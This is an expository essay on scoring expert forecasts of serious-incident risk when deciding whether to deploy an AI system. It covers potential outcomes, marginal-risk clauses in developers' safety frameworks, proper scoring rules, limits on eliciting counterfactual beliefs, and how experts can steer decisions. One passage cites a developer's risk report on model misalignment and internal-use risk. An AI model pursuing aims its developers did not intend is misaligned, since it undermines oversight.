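# Forecasting what happens if an AI system is not deployed: scoring only the observed branch when experts share evidence

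## The deployment question and how forecasts are scored

Forecast elicitation is the study of how to get people to state what they believe about uncertain events. The usual method is to pay a forecaster based on her stated probability and what then happened, using a formula under which she expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief. Meteorology was an early application because a forecast of rain can be checked within a day. Forecasts that guide a decision are harder to reward because the decision maker wants to know what would follow from each option but can observe only what follows from the one taken.

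Suppose an office, inside a company or a regulator, must decide whether to deploy a new AI system. It asks an outside expert for the chance of a serious incident in the next twelve months. She says 10% if the office deploys the system and 4% if it does not. By her estimates, deployment adds 6 percentage points of risk. This difference matters more to the decision than the 10% does, because a 10% risk that would have been 9% without deployment calls for a different decision.

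"Serious incident" needs a definition that applies whether or not the system is deployed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That threshold is adequate here, but the definition should count incidents of that size to which any AI system materially contributed. If only incidents involving the new system counted, the chance of one without deployment would be near zero by definition, and the office would learn nothing about whether the same attackers would have succeeded with another tool.

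### Two outcomes, one of which happens

Write Y(1) for what happens over the year if the office deploys the system, and Y(0) for what happens over the same year if it does not, with 1 for a serious incident and 0 for none. Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes. The expert's forecasts are P(Y(1) = 1) = 0.10 and P(Y(0) = 1) = 0.04, and the expected effect of deployment is the difference, 0.06. Let D be 1 if the office deploys and 0 if it does not. The outcome that anyone can observe is then

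Y = D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0).

When D is 1, the second term vanishes. Better monitoring would not reveal Y(0), because it now describes a year that did not happen. Drug researchers address the same problem by giving the drug to half of a large group and comparing the two halves' averages, but the office has only one system and one year. If it withholds the system this year and deploys it next year, it sees Y(0) for this year and Y(1) for next year, but the attackers and rival systems will have changed by then.

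The expert's two numbers also don't determine how often deployment would change whether an incident happens. If every case that ends in an incident without deployment would also end in one with it, deployment causes an incident with probability 6% and never prevents one. If no case would end in an incident both with and without deployment, deployment causes one with probability 10% and prevents one with probability 4%, for example because defenders use the new system to stop an attack. The net effect is 6 percentage points either way, so an office that cares only about the overall chance of an incident can ignore the distinction, though some safety frameworks depend on it.

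### What "not deploying" means

The expert cannot forecast Y(0) until the office tells her what it would do instead of deploying. That choice can change the forecast by more than experts usually disagree.

Over a single year, withholding the system permanently is much the same as withholding it for that year, but the office still has to say whether its own staff may use it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the AI company Anthropic had developed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model, and that its staff were making heavy use of the more capable one. In its *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month, Anthropic considers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). For the kinds that are already known or that appear only in particular contexts, it judges catastrophic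 harm from external use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, most of that particular risk remains in the no-deployment branch when a company keeps a model off the market but its engineers rely on it.

Delay is the more common alternative, and it takes several forms. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the pause if its progress on safety and security by January fell short. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A forecaster would have to treat these as different branches, because a model whose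 training is delayed does not yet exist, while one held back from general release may exist and could still be given to selected customers.

The length of a delay matters too. Suppose the 6 percentage points that deployment adds to the chance of an incident build up evenly over the year. A six-month delay then removes half of them, leaving a 7% chance, while a six-week delay removes about 0.7 of a point. Someone who compares deploying now with deploying in six weeks, over a one-year window, will correctly find almost no difference between the two.

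A limited release, for example to a few hundred vetted users, falls between full deployment and no deployment. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then download and run, a limited release can only be a first step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

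The office does not choose what competitors do, so the forecast should include their likely reaction. The expert's 4% might come from a 25% chance that a rival fills the gap with a comparable system, with a 10% risk if that happens and a 2% risk if it does not (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%). If the office instead asks her to assume that a rival's model takes the system's place, she should answer 10%, and deployment adds no risk.

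| What happens if the office does not deploy now | Chance of a serious incident | Deployment now adds |
|---|---|---|
| It withholds the system all year; rivals do as they like | 4% | 6 points |
| It deploys after six months | 7% | 3 points |
| It admits a few hundred vetted users | 5% | 5 points |
| A rival's comparable model certainly replaces the system | 10% | 0 points |

The expert's 4% belongs to the first row, assuming the company's staff do not use the system either. The other rows are illustrations, and the 5% is a guess, but a spread from 0 to 6 points for one system and one expert is plausible. Two experts who answer 4% and 7% may differ only in how they interpret the question.

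### Marginal risk in the companies' own rules

AI developers already make comparisons of this kind in their frontier safety frameworks, usually under the name marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as documents that set out how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced systems before and during deployment. The baseline for comparison differs between frameworks.

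Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, an internal advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor it weighs is "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same capability thresholds. The section "Marginal risk" covers cases where a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but only if it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. This test compares deployment under weaker safeguards with deployment under full safeguards, given that the rival's model is already out. That is a narrower question than how much risk the deployment itself would add. The framework is still current, and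 OpenAI's governance framework, published in May 2026, calls it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) formally defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment on the grounds that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument concerns Y(0), the outcome if a system is not deployed, and it allows that not deploying could be the more dangerous branch.

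If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, describes the reporting of both kinds of risk as a way for the company to signal that industry-level risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, marginal and absolute risk are nearly the same, and the company commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

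The word "unavoidably" matters because it limits the claim to the risk that would remain whatever Anthropic did. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the company's whole strategy by arguing that its conduct changes what competitors do, and so lowers the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which Anthropic did not exist. Both claims can be true of different parts of the risk. Anyone forecasting Y(0) has to cover both parts, including how rivals would respond to a decision to hold back, which is probably the hardest thing in the forecast to estimate.

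Some thresholds avoid the problem by fixing the comparison at a past date. In its governance framework, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats, relative to the "baseline of tools available in 2021". For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Neither baseline describes what would happen if a model were withheld in 2026. A fixed baseline can still reveal risk that builds up over several releases. If each of ten successive releases adds one point of risk over its predecessor, each looks harmless against a baseline that is updated with every release, even though together they add ten points.

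Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In the notation above, this comes close to the case where Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0, which could have any probability from 6% to 10% given the expert's figures. The same framework defines its lower thresholds by uplift, the amount of help a model gives. Tse and colleagues compare open release of a model with closed release, which excludes the risk that both share. They leave loss-of-control risks out of their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse "relative to proprietary release".

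All of these comparisons depend on someone's judgement of what would happen otherwise, and that person often has a stake in the answer. Anthropic asks that the external reviewers of its risk reports have "reputational and other incentives making them likely to be candid". A payment rule is meant to provide such an incentive directly.

### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed outcome into a penalty or a payment. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define it as a penalty S(x, Q), where Q is the forecast and x is the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes P minimizes the expected penalty by reporting P. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

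The best-known strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score. A forecaster who reports probability q suffers a penalty of q² if the event does not happen and (1 − q)² if it does. Suppose she believes the probability is p. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Her report q does not affect the term p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain she is about the event. The other term is the squared difference between q and her belief p, so it is zero only when q = p.

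To turn this into money, let the office pay $1,000 times one minus the penalty. For an expert who believes that deployment carries a 10% chance of a serious incident, the options look like this:

| She reports | Pay if no incident | Pay if incident | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000.00 | $0.00 | $900.00 |
| 4% | $998.40 | $78.40 | $906.40 |
| 10% | $990.00 | $190.00 | $910.00 |
| 20% | $960.00 | $360.00 | $900.00 |
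| 50% | $750.00 | $750.00 | $750.00 |

An honest report earns the expert slightly more on average. Reporting 4% when she believes 10% costs her an average of $3.60, and an expert who hopes for more work from a company that likes low numbers might accept that loss. The office can increase the loss by multiplying every payment by the same factor, which doesn't change the best report.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast q and the outcome, which is q if there is no incident and 1 − q if there is one. An expert who believes the chance of an incident is 10% has an expected penalty of 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. This is lowest at q = 0, so she does best by reporting that an incident is impossible.

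An office that wants to subtract one forecast from another needs a strictly proper rule, because a rule that is only proper may not reward the exact number. Dawid and Musio show that any decision problem yields a proper rule, in which the decision maker acts on the forecast as if it were true and the forecaster bears the resulting loss. If the office buys insurance against an incident whenever the forecast exceeds 8%, reports of 10% and 50% lead to the same purchase and the same loss. An expert who believes the risk is 10% then has no reason to lie, but also no reason to report 10% rather than 50%.

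The guarantee holds only if the expert cares about her average pay and has no larger stake in the answer, and if somebody establishes afterwards whether the event happened. Her report also must not affect whether she gets a score or which event the office scores her on. A weather forecaster easily meets this last condition because her forecast doesn't change the weather, but an expert who advises on deployment may not.

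### Scoring only the branch that happens

Conditional scoring is the obvious way to pay the expert for her two forecasts. She reports q₁ for deployment and q₀ for no deployment. The office decides by a rule it has announced in advance, waits a year, and pays her for the forecast that matches the decision. It voids the other forecast, which has no effect on her pay. Her penalty is S(Y(1), q₁) if D = 1 and S(Y(0), q₀) if D = 0.

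How much this achieves depends on what the office can observe if it does not deploy its system. An incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage will reach the press and the regulators whether or not the office deploys, so the office can score whichever forecast applies. This is called two-sided observation. Each of the expert's forecasts has some chance of being tested, provided she thinks either decision is possible. But her forecasts also influence the decision, which makes steering possible, where she misreports to bring about the branch in which she expects the better score.

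Some events are less visible, such as somebody using an AI system during the year to write the code for a break-in at a hospital. If the office deploys, it has a fair chance of finding out. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, user feedback and support tickets among the ways it may detect an incident, and these depend largely on having a product in use. If the office withholds the system, the same attackers may turn to an open-weight model on their own machines, where, as Tse and colleagues note, the developer can neither observe the use nor trace it. Y(0) still has a value, because the break-in either happens or doesn't, but nobody can establish it. The office can therefore score an outcome only if it deploys, which is called one-sided observation. Under one-sided observation, the payment from conditional scoring never depends on q₀. The expert is paid the same for writing 4% or 40%, and a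 more sophisticated formula applied to the deployment outcome alone would not change that.

Most proposed repairs are forms of decoupling. The term covers any design that stops an expert's report from influencing whether she is scored, what she is scored against, or which branch pays her more. It takes four main forms:

- In a lottery over the decision, the office draws the branch at random with announced odds, so that no report can rule out either branch.
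- With separate panels, one group of experts advises on the decision while the office pays another group, which has no say in it, for its forecasts.
- In scoring against other experts, the office uses a colleague's forecast, the reference report, as the answer key when there is no outcome to use.
- Under a zero-sum score, each expert receives her own score minus the average score of her rivals, so that a branch that is easy for everyone to forecast pays nobody extra.

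A lottery can work with a single expert, but the other designs need several, so the experts' sources of information matter. People who assess the same AI system tend to read the same test results and company risk report. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, observe that combined forecasts are more useful when they come from diverse methods, so that their errors are not highly correlated. If five experts have all read the same flawed evaluation, they may all forecast 4%, and their agreement then adds little to the first forecast.

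## What no payment can reveal about an outcome that is never observed

Under one-sided observation, conditional scoring pays the expert the same whatever she writes for the no-deployment branch. A short proof shows that no contract can help, even one with a bonus for cautious numbers or a fee that varies with q₀.

### Writing out the expected payment

Take an event that the office can detect only through its own monitoring, such as a hospital break-in with AI-written code, and keep the expert's figures of 10% with deployment and 4% without. Let r stand for whatever she hands in, whether two probabilities, a long document or a choice from a menu of bets. The office deploys with probability d(r). If it deploys, it pays her A(r) if there is a break-in and B(r) if there is none. If it withholds the system it sees no outcome, so it can only pay an amount C(r) that depends on her report. Write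 p₁ and p₀ for what she really believes about the two branches. Her expected payment is

V(r) = d(r)·[p₁A(r) + (1 − p₁)B(r)] + (1 − d(r))·C(r).

With two-sided observation, C(r) would split into two amounts, weighted by p₀ and 1 − p₀. Here it can't be split that way, so p₀ doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose two experts both believe the risk is 10% if the system is deployed. One believes the risk without deployment is 4%. The other believes it is 30%, perhaps because she expects hospitals to use the new system to find and fix their own weaknesses. They would give the office opposite advice, since one thinks deployment adds 6 percentage points of risk and the other thinks it removes 20. But V(r) is the same for both experts for every report r, so they rank all possible reports identically. If (10%, 4%) is the single best report for the first expert, it is also the single best report for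 the second, who has to lie to earn the most.

A bonus for keeping the two forecasts close together can lead both experts to report 10% for each, and a bonus for a low no-deployment forecast, q₀, leads them both to report zero for it. The office can at best make the experts indifferent to which q₀ they report, for example by paying a flat fee for that forecast.

Many indifferent experts would tell the truth anyway. But working out what would happen without deployment takes effort, and Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that an expert has no financial reason to make an effort that doesn't affect her pay. The payment also doesn't offset any outside interest she has in misstating p₀. She loses no money by misstating it, whereas understating the deployment risk as 4% cost the expert an average of $3.60 under the Brier payment.

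The proof follows one by Chen, Kash and colleagues in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Both proofs express expected pay as a sum over actions and outcomes, and compare two beliefs that differ on a single action. In their proof, the belief about that action does not affect expected pay because the decision maker has no chance of taking it. Here the office may well withhold the system, but the belief about what would happen then does not affect expected pay because pay cannot vary with an outcome that nobody sees.

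The argument also has a geometric version. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) note that, for any fixed report, expected pay is linear in the expert's beliefs. Her maximum expected pay is therefore the upper edge of many straight lines, which is a convex function. They show that, for decisions like this one, a payment rule is strictly proper only if that function is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. Under one-sided observation the function is flat in the direction of p₀, so no payment rule can be strictly proper.

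### Why a lottery does not help

The proof allows d(r) to be any probability, so it already covers a lottery. If the office tosses a coin and withholds the system as a result, it still sees no outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that a lottery with some chance of every action makes honest incentives possible, but they assume that whichever action the decision maker takes produces an outcome to score. Their method pays more for forecasts about unlikely actions, which doesn't help here because a payment that doesn't depend on p₀ still doesn't depend on it when made larger.

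### What it would take to get around the proof

The proof assumes that nothing the office sees depends on Y(0), that the expert's pay doesn't depend on anyone else's report, that the office assumes no link between the branches, and that the expert cares only about her pay. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make the expert's incentives depend on p₀, but doing so has a drawback.

The office might learn the outcome later, for example because the police seize the attackers' computers. Suppose it has a 5% chance of learning whether a break-in happened in a year without deployment. An expert who believes the probability of a break-in is 4% but reports 30% raises her expected Brier penalty by 0.26², or 0.0676. At $1,000 a point, that costs her $67.60 if scoring is certain, but only $3.38 on average if the chance of scoring is 5%. Paying twenty times as much per point restores the full incentive.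 Lehmann makes the same point about replication, where people have reason to forecast honestly whether ten studies will replicate as long as somebody may replicate one of them. The chance of scoring must not depend on the expert's report or on the answer. The office must also have some real chance of withholding the system, because police work cannot recover Y(0) after deployment.

A proxy is something visible that tends to accompany the hidden outcome, such as a rise in the number of hospitals reporting computer outages. Suppose that, in a year without deployment, the rise has a 60% chance if there is a break-in and a 10% chance if there is none. An expert who thinks a break-in has a 4% chance would then give the rise a 12% chance, and one who thinks it has a 30% chance would give the rise 25%. The office can score forecasts of the rise and work backwards to p₀. Frongillo and Kash show that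 this works if the link between the hidden and visible outcomes is known and invertible. If outages were equally likely with and without a break-in, both experts would forecast the same figure and the office would learn nothing about p₀.

Using other experts' reports can also make an expert's expected payment depend on p₀, because an expert who believes 30% probably expects higher forecasts from her colleagues than one who believes 4%. Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms that pay people by comparing their reports, and gives the consequences of "the decision not taken" as one example of their use. Many of them make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to earn more by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. Lehmann finds the evidence that they work in practice sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business.

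The office could instead assume a causal model that links the branches, and compute the missing outcome. Suppose break-ins cost hospitals an average of $100 million a year with deployment and $60 million without, with the same spread around both averages. The office deploys, and the losses come to $150 million. What would they have been otherwise? Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, shows that the answer depends on the correlation between the two potential outcomes:

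| Assumed correlation between the branches | Estimated losses without deployment |
|---|---|
| 0 (the bad year says nothing about the other branch) | $60 million |
| 0.5 | $85 million |
| 1 (the year would have been just as unlucky) | $110 million |

Bodik proves that models with different correlations can fit all the observable data and still give different answers. Earlier work cited by Bodik found positive correlations, typically above 0.5, in more than 30 real datasets. Without richer data, though, Bodik recommends trying a range of values instead of picking one. *CAFE* (2026) gets a single answer by making the stronger assumptions that the data include every relevant variable, and that whatever the model leaves unexplained adds to the outcome and carries over to the other branch. In a model with only the decision and the losses, these assumptions give $110 million.

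If the office scores q₀ against a computed figure like this, it pays the expert to predict the output of the office's own model, so she benefits from learning which correlation the model uses. The office also needs a source for the $60 million average. Bodik's method estimates that average from cases that did not receive the treatment, but one-sided observation provides no outcomes for those cases.

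Researchers who test causal models have a similar problem. According to *ProCause* (2025), they commonly simulate the data so that they know both outcomes. An office could test forecasters this way and learn who reasons well about simulated decisions, but paying forecasters for those answers gives them no reason to be honest about the real decision.

If an expert has her own stake in the outcome, the price she puts on deployment can reveal p₀, provided the office already knows p₁ and the size of her stake. Suppose she insures hospitals and would lose $10,000 in a break-in, whether or not the office deploys the system. If she believes the chance of a break-in is 10% with deployment and 4% without, she expects to lose $1,000 with deployment and $400 without, so she would accept deployment for a payment of $600. If she believes the chances are 10% and 30%, she would pay up to $2,000 to have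 the system deployed. But if the office assumes a stake of $10,000 when she would actually lose $20,000, it will read a price of $600 as a difference of 6 percentage points when the difference is 3. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the general form of this difficulty: two people with different beliefs and different stakes can have identical preferences, and then no mechanism gives both of them a reason to tell the truth.

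### Two meanings of counterfactual harm

Suppose the office solves these problems, or anyone can observe the event in either branch, and it has honest forecasts of a 10% chance of an incident with deployment and 4% without. The question "how much harm would deployment cause?" still has two possible meanings. It can mean the difference in average outcomes, which is 6 percentage points. It can also mean the probability that deployment causes an incident that would not otherwise have happened, P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0). The two are equal only if deployment never prevents an incident.

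Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so their average effects are identical. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. By this definition, treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms none. Richens and colleagues think this is why doctors prefer treatment 1.

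### From 10% and 4% to a range

Let x be the probability that an incident would happen whether or not the system is deployed. Deployment then causes an incident with probability 0.10 − x and prevents one with probability 0.04 − x. None of these probabilities can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.04.

| | x = 4% | x = 0.4% (branches independent) | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident in both branches | 4% | 0.4% | 0% |
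| Deployment causes an incident | 6% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Deployment prevents an incident | 0% | 3.6% | 4% |
| No incident in either branch | 90% | 86.4% | 86% |

The probability of causing an incident therefore lies between 6% and 10%.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the quantity in the second row the probability of necessity and sufficiency. They show that, for any two risks, it is at least the larger of zero and P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1), and at most the smaller of P(Y(1) = 1) and P(Y(0) = 0). With risks of 10% and 4%, the lower bound is 10% − 4% = 6% and the upper bound is the smaller of 10% and 96%, which gives the same range of 6% to 10%. The bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions.

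If the decision to deploy carries no information about the outcome, as with a lottery, and an incident follows deployment, the chance that it would not have happened otherwise is between 60% and 100%. This is the range above divided by the 10% risk of an incident with deployment. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles a risk, which guarantees that this chance is above 50%. Here deployment multiplies the risk by 2.5.

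### Why a lottery cannot narrow the range

Suppose 10,000 offices each toss a coin to decide whether to deploy an AI system, and everyone can see whether an incident follows in either case. About 5,000 deploy and have 500 incidents, while the other 5,000 do not and have 200. These counts establish the 10% and the 4%, but they would be the same whether x is 0 or 4%, because no office ever sees both of its outcomes. More generally, Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited randomized data cannot determine the fraction of people whom a change makes worse off, except in degenerate cases such as when the outcome under one of the options is certain.

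With two-sided observation, an expert's expected payment depends on p₁ and p₀ but not on x. An expert who thinks deployment never prevents an incident and one who thinks it prevents one in 4% of cases therefore rank all reports identically by expected payment, provided they agree on the 10% and the 4%. The office can work out from those two figures that the probability of deployment causing an incident is between 6% and 10%. If an expert offers 7%, the office should ask for her reasons, because no payment based on the outcome can test that figure.

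*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) and Kallus both narrow the bounds by using facts known before the decision. Suppose there is an even chance that hospitals have patched a widespread flaw, and the office knows whether they have. If they haven't, the risk of an incident is 18% with deployment and 2% without. If they have, it is 2% with deployment and 6% without. The averages are still 10% and 4%, but deployment now causes an incident at least 16% of the time when the flaw is unpatched, and so at least 8% of the time overall. The upper limit stays at 10%. It would fall only if the two risks added up to more than 100% in some circumstances, which is unlikely for rare events.

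Data on free choices can help too. Suppose that in another large group of comparable offices, each decides for itself, half deploy, and 1.5% of the group has an incident. If all of them had deployed, 10% would have had one, so at least 8.5% must have avoided an incident by withholding their systems. Combining both kinds of data, Tian and Pearl's bounds give a range of 8.5% to 10% for the share of offices where deploying would cause an incident and withholding would prevent it. An office with one system and one year of data has no such group to learn from.

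Otherwise the office has to assume something about how incidents are caused. If it assumes that deployment can never prevent an incident, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the range narrows to a single value, 6%. That assumption is hard to justify for a system that defenders can use as well as attackers. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) takes a more modest approach, tightening the bounds with whatever part of the causal structure is known.

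### Whether the second meaning should affect the decision

Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and a default action equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. If each point of incident risk counts as one unit, deployment lowers expected utility by 6 units whatever x is. An office that gives double weight to harm it causes would instead count a loss of 12 units if x is 4% (2 × 6) and 16 if x is 0 (2 × 10 − 4). If deployment had other benefits worth 14 units, the office's decision would depend on x, which nobody can measure.

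*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an ongoing dispute in medicine about whether to give harm this extra weight. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl also want to consider the probability of harm. The standard rule is easier for the office to use because it needs only the two risks.

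Beckers and colleagues also object to how Richens and colleagues measure harm. If the default is no treatment, then refusing to treat anyone harms nobody, however many patients die. By the same measure, an office that took withholding as its default could never cause harm by withholding a system that would have prevented an incident. Beckers and colleagues instead compare each option with all the others and take a cure as the default outcome. Assuming the treatments' effects are independent, they find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die under it and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. Treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues reply that this approach can classify harmless actions as harmful and is intractable for all but simple causal models.

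The two groups also treat backup causes differently. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. They count the heart attack as harmful because it actually killed him, even though he would have died anyway. Similarly, attackers might use the office's system to cause an incident in March when they would otherwise have used a rival's system in April. Y(1) and Y(0) are then both 1, so the case falls under x and outside the range from 6% to 10%, although on this view the deployment did cause harm. That could matter a great deal to a court, but it matters less to an office deciding in January, since withholding the system would only have delayed the incident by a month.

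## How payment for one branch lets an expert steer the decision

The office can check the expert's 10% forecast for deployment only if it deploys, and her forecasts influence that decision. So even an expert who doesn't otherwise care what the office decides may care which of her forecasts it tests.

### Preferring the option that is easier to predict

Othman and Sandholm (2010) first worked out this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. In their example, an expert forecasts the chance of success for two options, and the decision maker takes whichever option the expert rates higher. The expert's pay is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. She believes that option A has a 50% chance of success and option B a 25% chance.

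If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes A, and she scores ln 0.5 = −0.69 whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose she instead claims that A has a 20% chance of succeeding and stays honest about B. The decision maker then takes B, the worse option, and the expert's expected score rises to 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so an expert paid by it for forecasting a fixed event expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. But an honest forecaster expects a higher score on more predictable events, and the lowest score on a coin toss. The same is true of the Brier score, whose expected penalty for an honest report p is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for A and about 0.19 for B.

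Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule can avoid this when the decision maker always takes the best action. A rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that a forecast of 70% followed by success scores the same as a forecast of 30% followed by failure. An honest expert then expects the same score from a 25% option as from a 75% one. Strict properness also requires her expected score to be a strictly convex function of the probability, so it is lowest at 50%, and she will always prefer a 25% option to a 50% one.

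An asymmetric rule can do better. Let q be her forecast for the option taken, and pay her 2q − q² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails. If she believes p, she expects

2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²,

which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². That rises with p, so she now expects 0.25 from A and 0.0625 from B, and she wants the decision maker to take A. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, derive this rule, which is Othman and Sandholm's, as a special case of a general theorem. It is quasi-strictly proper, meaning that the expert does best by being honest about any action the decision maker might take, but can write what she likes about the others as long as the decision stays the same. Here she could put B anywhere below 50%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*,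 call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about the branches that can occur after the expert has reported, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those that can't. Othman and Sandholm's rule rewards only observational correctness.

The probability of a serious incident is usually well below 50%, so the safer branch is usually also the easier one to predict. If everyone can see the outcome in whichever branch is chosen, and the office picks the branch with the lower risk, the Brier score happens to give the expert an incentive to steer toward the branch the office wants. But an office that cared only about incidents would rarely deploy anything. Suppose it accepts up to 8 percentage points of added risk in return for the system's benefits. The expert believes that deployment adds 6 points, raising the risk from 4% to 10%. If she reports this, the office deploys and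 she expects $910 under the Brier payment. If she reports 13% for deployment and an honest 4% for withholding, the added risk appears to be 9 points, so the office withholds the system and she expects $961.60. The lie earns her $51.60 more on average, and the office loses a deployment it would have wanted.

### Paying for improvements in a market

With several experts, an office could run a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. The office publishes a forecast for each possible action, and the experts take turns changing the forecasts. For the action taken, each expert receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Bets on the other actions are void.

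Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she corrects A's figure and leaves B's alone, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the forecast for B. If she also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the Brier payment for her correction to A's figure is 0.1² × $1,000 = $10 on average. The manager has then hired a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance.

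*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit, but an expert thinks the chance is one third, slightly worse than the two fifths that she and the market both give to wind. If she reports this, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing for what she knows about solar. She does better to report her true estimate for solar but claim that wind has no chance, so that the company invests in solar and she is paid for her forecast.

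A safety evaluator could be in the same position. Suppose the market puts the risk from deployment at 4%, and the office will deploy if the final figure is 5% or less. She finds a flaw that she thinks raises the risk to 10%. If she moves the forecast to 10%, the office withholds the system. If it can observe an outcome only after deployment, it can't score her forecast and pays her nothing. If she moves the forecast to 5% instead, the office deploys, and she expects to earn (0.06² − 0.05²) × $1,000 = $1.10 for the improvement. The sum is trivial, but it gives her a reason to conceal the flaw.

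The asymmetric scoring rule that works for one expert fails in a market. Othman and Sandholm consider a trader who believes two options have chances of success of 80% and 75% when the market says 80% and 30%. If she corrects the second forecast to 75%, the decision maker still chooses the first option and she earns nothing, so she raises the second to 81% instead. A later trader who shares her beliefs gains nothing by correcting the false forecast, so it may remain. They show that every scoring rule can be manipulated in a similar way when the decision maker takes the best action, because each expert pays the score of the forecast she replaced, and that amount depends on which action is taken.

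Chen and Kash suggest paying some traders for their own forecasts without subtracting the score of the previous forecast. This restores the single-expert incentives, but the cost grows with the number of traders paid, so they propose making the offer only occasionally, perhaps to one random trader a day. They also point out that a trader who trusts the market to reach the right answer eventually has no reason to steer, because she doesn't think she can. More thorough repairs change the decision rule, as Chen and colleagues' lottery over the decision does, or the competition, as the zero-sum contest in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) does.

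### Overstating and understating the risk

A single expert advising an office that can score her forecast only if it deploys the AI system may steer it toward or away from deployment, depending on whether the office pays her for accuracy or charges her for inaccuracy.

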